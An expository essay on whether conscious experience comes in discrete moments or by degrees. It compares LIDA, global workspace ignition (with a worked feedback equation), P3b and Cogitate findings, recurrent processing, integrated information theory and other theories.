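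### A discrete model that behaves like a sliding window

With carry-over, LIDA's threshold depends on P in the same way as the travelling moment's depends on M. The agent's success therefore shows, as its designers wanted, that a discrete model can accommodate Allport's results, but those results no longer favour discreteness. They are evidence that something about the lines lasts for somewhat less than a tenth of a second, which could equally be true of a continuous system.

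Psychologists met this problem long before LIDA. Efron and Lee (1971), in *The Visual Persistence of a Moving Stroboscopically Illuminated Object*, compared perceptual moments with visual persistence, in which an image outlasts its stimulus, and found that either could explain their results. However, moments could do so only if their length varied with the stimulus, which a constant clock in the brain would not allow. Efron and Lee thought this made the hypothesis much less useful. LIDA's designers can accept variable persistence more easily, since they already let it depend on attention. But a match with any one experiment is weaker evidence for the model the more freely P can vary.

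Carry-over does help with another difficulty. One patient with brain damage saw the world as a series of still images and could not tell when to stop pouring tea. White asks why, if each moment is static, other people don't experience a faster version of this. One answer he considers is that information smears across several frames, which hides the breaks between them. LIDA's lingering percepts could do this, but the smearing would also hide the breaks from an experimenter.

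The two models still differ in that LIDA updates its conscious contents at intervals, while a sliding window updates them continuously. Suppose that P is 90 milliseconds, broadcasts come every 80 milliseconds and the full-screen display has a cycle of 100 milliseconds. The dark gap then climbs four-fifths of the screen between one broadcast and the next. A viewer who inferred movement by comparing successive broadcasts would see this as a drop of one-fifth, just as wagon wheels in a film can seem to turn backwards. The gap would appear to move steadily up only if broadcasts came less than half a cycle apart, or more than twenty times a second. If people always see it climb, LIDA needs either a much faster broadcast rate or another source for the perception of movement.

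The impression of movement could also come from a single broadcast that includes the information that the lines are moving up, since VanRullen (2016) allows a discrete moment to contain a static representation of something that takes time. LIDA would then need a detector that registers movement before the broadcast, and Madl and colleagues describe none in this agent. With such a detector, the speed at which the array seems to stop would be the detector's limit, and Allport's thresholds would not measure the length of a conscious moment.

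## Workspace ignition and all-or-none access

In LIDA, a content enters consciousness all at once because the designers made each broadcast a contest with one winner. The global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues have developed since 1998, attributes the abruptness to the way nerve cells excite one another. Beyond a certain strength, this mutual excitation sustains itself and spreads, a process they call ignition. Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, still presents ignition as a key prediction of the theory and describes conscious access as a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as the freezing of water.

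### How a brief stimulus sets off ignition

According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), three things must happen for the viewer to become conscious of the faint word "river". Neurons in her visual cortex must represent the word by their firing. This firing must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second network, which includes parts of the parietal cortex (towards the top and back of the brain) and the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead). The visual areas and this network must then excite each other until their joint activity sustains itself.

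Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated this process with four levels of brain areas, each with separate groups of neurons for two possible stimuli. A stimulus sent a wave of activity up through the levels. If the wave activated the higher areas strongly enough, they sent excitation back down to the areas that had activated them. Without these downward connections, the activity lasted only about as long as the stimulus. With them, even a very brief stimulus set off 200–300 milliseconds of firing at all four levels if it lasted longer than a critical duration.

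The firing stopped because active neurons gradually became harder to excite. Without this fatigue, the ignited state lasted almost indefinitely, so Dehaene and Changeux treat the 200–300 millisecond figure as only a rough guide. While one group of neurons was ignited, it inhibited its rival, and a stimulus that arrived during that time produced only a short wave.

The critical duration was about 5 milliseconds when the simulated brain was highly aroused and more than 30 when its arousal was low. As Dehaene and Changeux increased the chemical signals that wake the cortex, the strength of its spontaneous rhythms grew smoothly from zero. In their model, wakefulness is therefore graded, while access to each content is all-or-none.

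### The switch in one equation

A single equation is enough to reproduce the switch:

T dx/dt = −x + S(b(wx + I − h)), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here x is the activity of the neurons that represent the word, on a scale from 0 to 1. I is the input from the visual areas, h is a threshold, and w is the strength of the feedback by which the neurons excite themselves. The logistic function S turns the total excitation into a response, b sets its steepness, and T sets how fast x changes. The term −x makes activity decay unless input or feedback sustains it.

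Activity settles where x = S(b(wx + I − h)). On a graph, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve. The slope of the logistic function is S(1 − S), which is at most 1/4, so the curve's slope is at most bw/4. If bw is 4 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line and crosses it only once. Each input then has one settled level of activity, which changes smoothly as the input changes.

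If bw is more than 4, the curve crosses the line three times for a range of inputs. The lowest and highest crossings are stable, because activity that moves slightly away from either returns to it. Activity that moves slightly away from the middle crossing continues to move away, so this crossing is a threshold between the two stable states.

With b = 8 and h = 0.5, activity settles at these levels as the input slowly rises from zero:

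| Input (I) | Weak feedback (w = 0.25, so bw = 2) | Strong feedback (w = 1, so bw = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With weak feedback, raising the input by 0.01 never raises the activity by more than about 0.04, but with strong feedback, raising the input from 0.13 to 0.14 raises the activity from 0.12 to 0.99.

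The two circuits also differ after the input stops. With weak feedback, activity falls back to 0.02. With strong feedback, activity is stable at both 0.02 and 0.98 without input, so a circuit that has switched on stays on. The threshold between the two states is 0.5, and a brief input must last long enough to push activity past it to switch the circuit on. An input of 0.5 takes about 0.83T to do this, or 17 milliseconds if T is 20 milliseconds, so the circuit has a critical duration like the one in the simulation. Because the equation leaves out fatigue, only inhibition that pushes the input below −0.13 can switch the circuit off.

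A system can have two stable states that both lie well between zero and full activity. For example, if w is 0.55, bw is 4.4, just above the minimum for two stable states, and an input of 0.225 gives stable levels of 0.25 and 0.75. All-or-none access therefore needs feedback well above that minimum.

### Why average responses are not enough

Suppose an experimenter shows a word at three strengths, and the average brain response is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the maximum. A circuit with weak feedback could respond at exactly those levels on every trial. An all-or-none circuit that responded fully on 25%, 50% and 75% of trials, and not at all on the rest, would have the same averages.

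The same stimulus can ignite the workspace on one trial and fail on the next because the brain's spontaneous activity varies. Dehaene and Changeux simulated 100 trials with an identical 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the critical duration. The first, upward wave of activity appeared on most trials. The second wave, which depends on feedback, was either strong or absent, with few cases in between. The phase of the spontaneous rhythm in the lowest area was the only large-scale measure they tried that helped predict whether the second wave would be strong or absent.

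An influential early test of the theory in people relied on averages. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007, *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*) showed 12 people a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters around the same spot. The mask appeared 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit did. On every trial, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how visible it was, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

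The share of digits that people reported seeing rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds. Brain waves in the first quarter of a second either hardly changed with the delay or grew without the same steep rise. Only the P3, a positive wave that peaked at about 370 milliseconds, followed the same S-shaped curve as the reports, and the curve emerged at 270–300 milliseconds. At a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds, the P3 was also the only wave that differed clearly between digits people reported seeing and digits they reported missing.

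These results fit ignition, but a gradual response without a switch can also produce a steep average. Digits that people said they had not seen still evoked a small P3-like wave, larger than the one after a mask alone. The theory can accommodate this finding, because in the simulation the upward wave of activity usually reached even the highest level without igniting it. But the finding means that activity in the higher areas can have more than two strengths.

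### Single trials, with and without a task

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for the switch in the variation between trials. A response that switches between 0 and 1 varies most near threshold. Its standard deviation is 0.5 if it turns on in half the trials and zero if it always or never turns on. A gradual response with constant noise varies equally at every stimulus strength.

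The researchers played 200-millisecond French vowels to 20 listeners in continuous noise, at five levels of loudness around the threshold of hearing. Each listener heard 160 trials at each level and 160 with noise alone. In one session, the listeners identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the other, they heard the same sounds but did only unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic. For each listener, the researchers trained a statistical classifier to distinguish the loudest vowels from noise alone, using the pattern of voltages across 64 scalp electrodes. They then measured how vowel-like the brain's response was on each trial.

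Until about 200 milliseconds after the vowel, the variability was flat or rose slightly with loudness. From about 250 milliseconds it peaked near the threshold, and the single-trial responses fell into two clusters. When Sergent and colleagues fitted models to the data, a gradual model did best up to 250 milliseconds and a switch model did best for most of the period from 250 to 700. The average response was already rising non-linearly with loudness at around 150 milliseconds, when there was no sign of a switch, so a non-linear average can wrongly suggest one.

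The cluster into which the brain's response fell also predicted whether a listener would report hearing a vowel near threshold. The predictions scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the model was fitted without any reports.

The late variability peak also appeared when listeners had no task involving the sounds, though at somewhat louder vowels. At random moments in this session, the researchers asked listeners what was on their minds, and they answered "the sound" 19% of the time. Brain activity 250–700 milliseconds after the preceding vowel predicted these answers. Seven other people who had never done the listening task showed the same pattern. The need to choose an answer on every trial therefore cannot explain the switch, although listeners still had to give occasional reports.

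A circuit that does not sustain itself can also produce two clusters of responses. If the one-variable model has no feedback (w = 0) but its input varies randomly from trial to trial, then with b at 8, responses at the midpoint form two clusters once the standard deviation of the input exceeds about 0.18, because the steep curve pushes most of them towards 0 or 1. Sergent and colleagues compared the switch with a gradual response that has a single cluster at each loudness, and with no response, but not with a steep response to variable input. Slowly raising and then lowering the strength of a continuous sound would test more directly whether the circuit sustains itself. A self-sustaining circuit should switch on at a higher strength than the one at which it switches off, whereas a circuit with a steep response but no feedback should do both at the same strength.

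After switching, the brain also might not settle into a fixed state as x does in the equation. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (2017) describes slow brain activity during conscious perception as following a trajectory that small differences in starting conditions do not disturb. Larger differences send the activity onto another trajectory, which is associated with unconscious processing. There would still be two possible outcomes, but the activity would keep changing in both.

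### Does the P3b reflect awareness or report?

Del Cul and colleagues took the P3 to be an important correlate of conscious perception. Researchers have since disputed the role of its later part, the P3b, which is strongest over the central and rear scalp. Participants usually have to choose an answer and remember it, and those processes might produce the wave. A decision between "seen" and "not seen" is all-or-none, so if the P3b reflects that decision, its S-shaped curve is little evidence about whether the digit became conscious abruptly or gradually.

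The P3 wave may be neither necessary nor sufficient for awareness. In the passive session of Sergent and colleagues' study, the P3 disappeared although late activity continued. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (2014) reports a P3b after colours that mattered for the task but that people were apparently unaware of. Unseen colours produced no P3b when they did not matter for the task.

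The missing report task explains the loss of the P3b better than a less clear experience does. People who don't have to report a stimulus may pay less attention to it and so experience it less clearly, which might weaken the wave. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*. Their participants did have a degraded experience when they did not have to report, but in a second experiment this kind of degradation had no effect on the size of the P3b.

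*The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence* (2019), by contrast, reports that the P3 was larger when people were aware of a stimulus than when they were not, whether they were slightly or highly confident. An earlier study had found this difference only at high confidence, which suggested that the wave tracked confidence alone. The newer result makes that less likely. But people still had to report their awareness, so the experiment cannot separate awareness from the processes that lead to a report.

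Sergent and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. A classifier trained on the active session captured nearly all of the late activity in the passive one, but one trained on the passive session missed part of the late activity in the active one. They conclude that the late wave during a task combines activity related to access with activity related to deciding. In their account, a sound first enters a "global playground", a broad network that holds and shares it for several hundred milliseconds for no particular purpose. A task adds decision processes and turns the playground into a workspace.

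They acknowledge that the passive activity might lie mainly in the temporal lobes, near the auditory cortex, because scalp recordings locate activity poorly. In that case the experiment would have found a switch without showing that the sound was broadcast widely. Results from other methods are compatible with a wider network. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) describes an experiment that used changes in the pupils and eye movements to infer whether people had seen faint faces, without asking them. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, conclude from a range of such studies that removing the need to report greatly reduces prefrontal activity but usually leaves some, particularly in the inferior frontal cortex.

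### Pictures that stay on the screen

Most tests of ignition use brief or barely perceptible stimuli, but people usually look at things for longer and see them clearly. An account of how a content enters consciousness also has to cover how it stays there. In the 2005 simulation, stimuli shorter than about 230 milliseconds all produced activity of the same length. With longer stimuli, activity in the lowest area lasted about as long as the stimulus, because the neurons were by then too fatigued to keep firing without input.

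Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in ten epilepsy patients. The patients looked at clearly visible faces, watches, animals and other objects for 300 to 1,500 milliseconds and pressed a button only for rare targets, which the researchers left out of the analysis. Activity fell by about 80% within a second, even while the picture remained on the screen. But the pattern of activity across electrodes in the visual areas still carried information about the picture's category until a few hundred milliseconds after it disappeared. In prefrontal and parietal cortex, this information was available only from about 150 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, however long it stayed.

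*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate consortium's much larger test of the workspace theory and integrated information theory. Defenders of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these, 120 were in a brain scanner, 102 had magnetic recordings of their brain activity, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull.

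The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3–0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it disappeared, because the blank screen is a new content. Integrated information theory predicted that activity towards the back of the brain would last as long as the experience. The electrodes inside the skull gave the clearest results:

| | Towards the back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
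|---|---|---|
| Electrodes analysed | 657 | 655 |
| Activity as long as the picture | 25 | Not predicted |
| Response when the picture appeared | Common | 123 |
| Predicted responses at both appearance and disappearance | About 10, mostly in visual areas | 0 |
| Accuracy in telling faces from objects (guessing is 50%) | Over 95%, for roughly as long as the picture lasted | About 70%, for 0.2–0.4 seconds |

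The prefrontal response when a picture appeared supports the theory's claim that new content reaches the workspace, and it occurred even when that kind of picture was irrelevant to the task. The lack of a response when the picture disappeared is a serious problem for the theory. Ferrante and colleagues note that the same methods detected responses to disappearance in visual areas, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive measurements therefore cannot explain the result. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but after only 0.15 seconds. Magnetic recordings also showed possible signs of this pattern in a frontal area, but they depended on the analysis settings and might have come from signals further back.

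A defender could reply that the participants were watching for targets and had no reason to attend to a picture's disappearance. Dehaene's summary of the theory in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) makes attention necessary for consciousness. But if the participants were conscious of the blank screen, it should have ignited the workspace, and if they were not, it is unclear what they experienced until the next picture. Dehaene also stresses that the workspace includes parietal as well as prefrontal cortex, but this does not obviously help, since Vishne and colleagues found no response to disappearance in parietal cortex either.

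Integrated information theory did no better overall. The consortium did not find the lasting synchrony between posterior areas that the theory requires, and information about which way a face was turned faded within about half a second, although the face remained in view. Face direction was also a problem for the workspace theory, because prefrontal recordings contained no detectable information about it, even though viewers could plainly see it. Either the prefrontal part of the workspace receives only some conscious contents, such as categories, or it represents the others in a way that these recordings missed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice.

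### What viewers experience between ignitions

If viewers were conscious of a picture only during ignition, a face that stayed on the screen for a second and a half would vanish from experience after a fraction of that time. Repeated ignitions could prevent this. At high levels of arousal, Dehaene and Changeux's network produced a "stream" of separate ignitions with sharp transitions between them, even without a stimulus. But if the same face triggered repeated ignitions, prefrontal cortex would carry information about it for as long as it was shown, even if their timing varied across trials. Neither Vishne and colleagues nor Ferrante and colleagues found such sustained information.

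The Cogitate predictions rely on silent storage, in which the brain keeps content in a latent form after ignition, perhaps as temporary changes in the connections between neurons, until the next ignition replaces it. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the updates can then be discrete while the experience is continuous, "spanning from one update to the next". On this reading, ignition explains how the contents of experience change.

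This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, which holds that a content is conscious when neurons represent it by firing and sustain one another's activity. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Dehaene lists information in dormant connections and information that no explicit pattern of firing represents among the unconscious forms of information. The Cogitate predictions themselves describe the silent state as non-conscious. If a silently stored face is still part of the viewer's experience, defenders of the workspace theory have to give up the claim that every conscious content is active. They could argue instead that the face remains available, but many memories are available without being conscious.

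Another possibility is that the lasting activity in visual areas underlies the experience of the face, while the brief frontal activity signals that something new has appeared. Vishne and colleagues suggest that experience may depend on the visual areas if it is continuous, and on the frontal and parietal areas if it consists of discrete updates. They recorded responses only to pictures that people could clearly see, so they can't rule out that unseen pictures produce equally lasting activity in the visual areas.

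The lack of a response when a picture disappears makes silent storage harder to defend. If a viewer keeps experiencing a stored face until another ignition replaces it, and the face's disappearance causes no ignition, she should still seem to see the face on the blank screen until the next picture appears. People do not see such lingering faces, so something other than a prefrontal ignition must end the experience. The most likely place to look for it is in the visual areas, where information about the picture fades soon after the picture disappears.

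## Theories that predict degrees, and theories that combine both

The lasting activity in visual areas fits Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, in which visual experience occurs in those areas and ignition is a later step that provides access. How something looks could then vary by degrees even if access to it does not.

### Feedback within the visual areas

In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues published, Lamme divides the brain's response to a picture into four stages. For about the first 100 milliseconds, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract features such as colour and movement. By about 200 milliseconds, this sweep may have reached frontal areas that prepare actions. Around the same time, higher visual areas begin to send signals back to lower ones, and neurons that respond to one small part of the picture start to reflect the whole picture. If this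 exchange spreads to frontal areas, the viewer can remember and report what she saw. Lamme believes that experience begins with the local feedback and that the spread to frontal areas adds only this access.

Anaesthetised animals still show the forward sweep, but not the feedback. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues showed people Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs give the impression of a shape that is not there. The researchers could tell from activity in visual cortex whether the discs had high or low contrast, even when a mask hid the figure or it fell within the attentional blink. Masking disrupted the activity that reflected the illusory shape, but the blink did not. On Lamme's theory, people who miss the figure during the blink still experience it but lack access to it. Lamme acknowledges that workspace theorists would call the same activity preconscious, so the experiment does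 not show where experience begins.

The theory doesn't clearly predict degrees either. Lamme sorts processing into two kinds, forward and recurrent. Feedback can vary in strength and in how many areas it involves, but the idea that stronger feedback makes a word look clearer would be an addition to the theory, though a natural one. The feedback equation for ignition also applies here. If the loops in visual cortex are weak, "river" could look gradually clearer as its contrast rises, but if they are strong, it could appear all at once, before the viewer has any access to it. The theory allows for graded experience alongside all-or-none access, but it predicts that combination only with an added assumption about the strength of the loops.

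### The quality of a representation

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, explicitly argues that a representation becomes available to consciousness by degrees, to the extent that it is strong, stable and distinctive. Its strength is how many processing units take part and how active they are. Its stability is how long the pattern of activity lasts. Its distinctiveness is how little that pattern overlaps with the patterns for similar things, such as "river" and "rover". Together, these three properties make up the quality of the representation.

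In Cleeremans's theory, however, a representation of higher quality can be less available to experience. Availability is the sum of two curves. The first is the representation's power to influence behaviour, which rises with quality. The second is the person's ability to control that influence, which is low for weak representations, highest for fairly strong ones and low again for those that practice has made automatic. Suppose influence is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for a weak, a strong and an automatic representation, and control is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Availability is then 0.2, 1.3 and 1.1. The numbers are illustrative, but the fall from strong to automatic representations is part of the theory. It is meant to explain why people hardly notice how they walk until they stumble.

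"Availability" is ambiguous in the same way as an average brain response. Half the maximum could mean half the clarity on every trial or full clarity on half the trials, and only the first is graded experience. Stability is similarly ambiguous. It comes in degrees if it means how long a representation lasts, but Cleeremans also cites a model by Mathis and Mozer in which a representation is stable once its network has stopped changing. On that definition, a word could become conscious at the moment the network settles.

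For Cleeremans, a high-quality representation is also not enough for consciousness. The system must form metarepresentations, which are representations of its own representations. Cleeremans describes a network, built by Geoffrey Hinton, that learned family relationships and developed internal units for nationality, although its input never specified nationality. The network used this information but did not represent the fact that it had it. A second network could form metarepresentations by taking the first network's internal states as its input. Without them, a pattern for "river" might be strong, stable and distinctive while the viewer remained unaware of the word.

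CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Cleeremans's European research project on the theory lists the existence of metarepresentations among the things on which consciousness depends "in a graded manner". Metarepresentations are patterns of activity and could also vary in quality, in which case the whole theory is graded. If a metarepresentation is either present or absent, the theory includes a step at the point where a good enough representation becomes conscious.

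Much of the theory concerns learning. In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, Cleeremans (2011) proposes that the brain learns to be conscious. The earlier paper applies the same continuum of quality to years of development, weeks of practice and a single trial. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* contrasts this gradual account of how people become aware of what they have learned with one in which a sudden change in how the brain represents unconscious knowledge makes it conscious. Even if the gradual account is right about learning, a word flashed on a given trial could still become conscious abruptly.

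### Integrated information: how much, in which system and for how long

For Cleeremans, degrees belong to a particular content, such as the word. Integrated information theory assigns an amount of consciousness to the whole experience.

The theory measures integrated information, which is roughly the information a system loses when it is divided at its weakest point. Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other's last state at every step. The state of the pair determines its next state exactly, but A's state alone gives no information about A's next state. Cutting the connections between the units would therefore destroy information that only the pair carries. If each unit copied its own last state instead, the cut would destroy no information.

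In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) first calculate the integrated information, φₛ, of every candidate system to find out which sets of units are conscious. They then add up the integrated information of all the parts of a conscious system's causal structure. The total, Φ, is the amount of consciousness, which can be small or large, so the theory is graded in this respect.

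In integrated information theory, the choice of which system is conscious is all-or-nothing. Your cortex overlaps with many other candidates, such as the cortex minus one neuron or the cortex together with the retina. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the overlapping candidate with the highest φₛ is conscious, and every neuron is either inside that system or outside it.

About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use this rule to predict that if someone gradually weakened these fibres, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Suppose φₛ is 6 for the left half and 5 for the right, while the whole brain's φₛ falls steadily from 10. As long as the whole brain's value is above 6, the whole brain excludes both halves. As soon as it drops below 6, the left half becomes a conscious system, and the right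 half does too because it does not overlap with the left.

In 2014 the theory used one measure both to choose the system and to give its amount of consciousness, so the left half would have started with as much consciousness as the whole brain had just before the split. With two measures, even the amount of consciousness, which is the graded part of the theory, can jump. When the whole brain's φₛ falls to 6, its Φ may be much higher than that of either half.

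The exclusion rule also selects the time grain with the most integrated information. One could describe the same neurons in steps of a millisecond, a tenth of a second or an hour, and the amount of integrated information would differ between these descriptions. For Tononi and Koch, the selected grain is the hundred milliseconds of their snapshots, and no faster or slower experiences occur at the same time. According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), experiences fill space and time without overlaps or gaps. The theory therefore predicts successive frames, but not the empty intervals that LIDA's designers propose.

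This is hard to apply to the faint word because Φ belongs to the whole experience, so a low value does not mean that one word in it looks dim. A high value does not mean that the experience is rich, either. In a large grid of inactive logic gates, Φ grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, yet Barrett and colleagues argue that the grid's experience would be an unchanging empty space. They recommend describing consciousness along several dimensions, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the contents vary and how complex their structure is.

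The predictions about frames and boundaries are only as secure as the exclusion rule. Albantakis and colleagues consider it self-evident that experience is definite in this way, whereas Barrett and colleagues consider it a reasonable assumption that introspection does not make obvious. Nobody has calculated φₛ for a brain, so the figure of a hundred milliseconds does not come from such a calculation. Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody can do it at present, because the formulas require that a system's next state depend only on its present one, and brain activity, as scientists usually model it, also depends on earlier states. The mathematics also assumes discrete time steps. Barrett and colleagues would like to rebuild the theory on continuous fields, as in physics, but it is not known whether the rebuilt theory would still predict separate frames.

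### From continuous activity to separate symbols

*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026) combines degrees and steps by assigning them to different brain systems. System C consists of sensory and motor networks whose activity varies continuously. System D performs one operation at a time on discrete symbols, or tokens. The thought of a river, for example, is the same token whether the person reads the word or hears it. Yang identifies conscious access with the translation between the two systems.

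The activity of n neurons at any moment is a point in a space with n dimensions. The points that sensory activity can reach form a smooth surface, or manifold, M. The translation T assigns a whole neighbourhood N(x) of this surface, around a point x, to a single token s from the set of tokens S:

T: N(x) ⊂ M → s ∈ S

The word "river" produces different points on the surface when it appears in faint letters, bold letters or italics, but they all map to the same token. No token lies halfway between "river" and "rover", so if the sensory activity drifts smoothly from one neighbourhood to the other, the token has to change abruptly. Access is therefore all-or-none by definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether the brain works this way, and Yang derives five predictions.

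The first is that activity varies in fewer independent ways in symbolic areas than in sensory ones, and the reduction is much larger for stimuli that people report. Researchers can measure this with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of activity along each independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

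Secondly, differences within a category should shrink. Suppose researchers record the response to "river" in two typefaces and to "tiger". The two versions of "river" should produce more similar patterns in symbolic areas than in sensory areas, while "river" and "tiger" should remain at least as different. A statistical classifier trained to tell the words apart in one typeface should then also tell them apart in the other.

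The third prediction is that if an experimenter shows a viewer the same faint word many times, the collapse should be strong on trials when she reports the word and weak or absent when she misses it. Masking and the attentional blink are suitable tests because the stimulus stays the same while the reports vary.

Yang also predicts a delay between the sensory pattern and the collapse, which practice can shorten but not remove. Researchers can look for this delay by training a classifier on activity at one moment and testing it at others. A classifier for the sensory pattern should work only briefly, because that pattern keeps changing, while a classifier for the token should work for longer.

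The last prediction is that when a person imagines or remembers a river, the brain should project the token back onto the sensory surface. Since T discards detail, this reverse projection cannot restore the original point. Sensory areas should therefore show a version of the pattern that seeing a river produces, with the category intact but fewer dimensions and less detail.

### How Yang's proposal differs from the workspace theory

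Several of these results would fit the workspace theory too, since ignition is also late, abrupt and closely linked to report. The difference is that workspace theorists regard broadcast as the decisive event, whereas Yang regards broadcast as a consequence of translation. Yang proposes three ways to separate them:

- If a representation ignites the frontal and parietal areas but keeps its continuous form, people should be unable to report it.
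- The collapse should appear earlier and more sharply in the anterior and medial temporal lobes than in frontal areas.
- In highly practised tasks, such as reading one's own language, the P3b should weaken while the collapse remains.

The P3b prediction is the least useful, because the wave may reflect report rather than awareness, and a workspace theorist could stop relying on it. Testing the first prediction would be decisive, but researchers would have to find or create a broadcast without a collapse. The prediction about where the collapse happens looks easiest to test, and Yang suggests using data like the Cogitate consortium's.

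A sharper test might look for fine detail in neural activity. In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues published, Dehaene predicts that workspace neurons carry information as detailed as the experience itself, even a tiny offset between two lines if the viewer attends to it. Yang predicts that symbolic areas discard such variation within a category. The Cogitate consortium's prefrontal recordings favour Yang because they lacked information about face direction. However, Dehaene describes recordings from monkeys in which prefrontal neurons carried detailed visual information, including which picture the animal had seen and its place in a sequence.

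Unconscious categorisation could be a bigger problem for Yang. Lamme cites evidence that a brain area specialising in faces responds even to faces that people cannot see. If the collapse also occurs for unseen stimuli, it cannot be what makes stimuli accessible. Yang can reply that such areas are still tied to vision, while a true symbol is independent of any one sense. Researchers would then have to decide which areas count as symbolic before they look for the collapse, because otherwise no result could count against the proposal.

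The first prediction also overlaps with Stephen Fleming's higher-order theory, in which consciousness depends on the brain monitoring its own perceptual states. Fleming expects the monitoring states to have fewer dimensions than the perceptual ones, but thinks they represent how reliable the perception is. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would have to show that the simplified activity represents the word's identity and not just the brain's confidence in having seen it.

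Yang presents all of this as predictions and reports no new experiment. No direct test appears to have been published yet.

Even if the predictions are confirmed, they will not show that felt experience is all-or-none, a question Yang deliberately sets aside. They also leave open how a viewer can report that a word looked faint. If the token for "river" is the same for faint and bold letters, she needs other information to make that report. A separate token for "faint" could supply it, but then her reports could distinguish only as many degrees of clarity as she has tokens for them.

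### Theories that start from discrete moments

A few theories assume from the start that consciousness occurs in separate moments. *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (Gillon, 2025) describes it as a sequence of packets of information. Each packet carries a list of numbers that rate features such as its coherence and emotional importance, and the overall size of these numbers is supposed to correspond to the intensity of the experience. If they are all zero, the system is unconscious, so the theory has a sharp boundary even though Gillon calls consciousness a continuum. The theory clearly combines separate episodes with graded intensity, but the ratings apply to a whole packet and not to a single faint word within it.

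Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction, links each conscious moment to a quantum event in tiny tubes inside neurons, in which many possible states collapse into one. Wiest and Puniani (2025) defend the theory in *Conscious active inference II*, partly by arguing that perception is discrete and that ordinary neural models are too continuous to explain this. Their main evidence is masking, but a continuous process that waits before producing a percept would also allow masking. Continuous equations can also produce abrupt changes, as they do in the model of ignition, so discrete percepts would not by themselves require quantum physics.

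These theories, LIDA and the workspace theory answer the three questions as follows:

| | Does experience come in separate episodes? | Can a content be experienced by degrees? | Can being conscious at all be a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | Separate broadcasts; gaps need a further assumption | Access is all-or-none; felt clarity not addressed | Not addressed |
| Global neuronal workspace | Separate ignitions; experience may continue between them | Access is all-or-none | Wakefulness is graded; borderline cases not addressed |
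| Recurrent processing | Not addressed | Possible, if local feedback is weak enough | Not addressed |
| Radical plasticity | Not addressed | Availability is graded; metarepresentations may add a step | Brains learn to be conscious, which suggests a gradual start |
| Integrated information | Successive frames without gaps | Unclear, because Φ describes the whole experience | Amount is graded, but each system is definitely conscious or not |
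| Yang's translation proposal | Separate access events; felt experience set aside | Access is all-or-none; felt clarity set aside | Not addressed |
| Gillon's modular theory | Separate packets; gaps not specified | Intensity is graded for each whole packet | Intensity is graded, with a sharp boundary at zero |
| Orchestrated objective reduction | Separate moments, each tied to a collapse | No clear prediction | Simple "proto-conscious" events occur even in non-living matter |

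## Whether a discrete mechanism implies discrete experience

Several of these theories describe a mechanism that works in separate steps, but LIDA and the workspace theory both need a further assumption to get from separate steps to separate experiences. The usual inference is this:

1. The mechanism behind conscious experience works in separate steps.
2. Experience depends on this mechanism.
3. Therefore, experience comes in separate steps.

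A discrete mechanism does not by itself imply discrete experience. A petrol engine burns fuel in separate explosions, but the car it drives moves smoothly. The inference also needs the premise that experience has the same structure in time as the mechanism that produces it.

That premise combines two claims. The first is that experience changes only when the mechanism takes a step, so experience would come in successive frames. The second is that experience stops whenever the mechanism pauses, which would leave the empty intervals that LIDA's designers propose.

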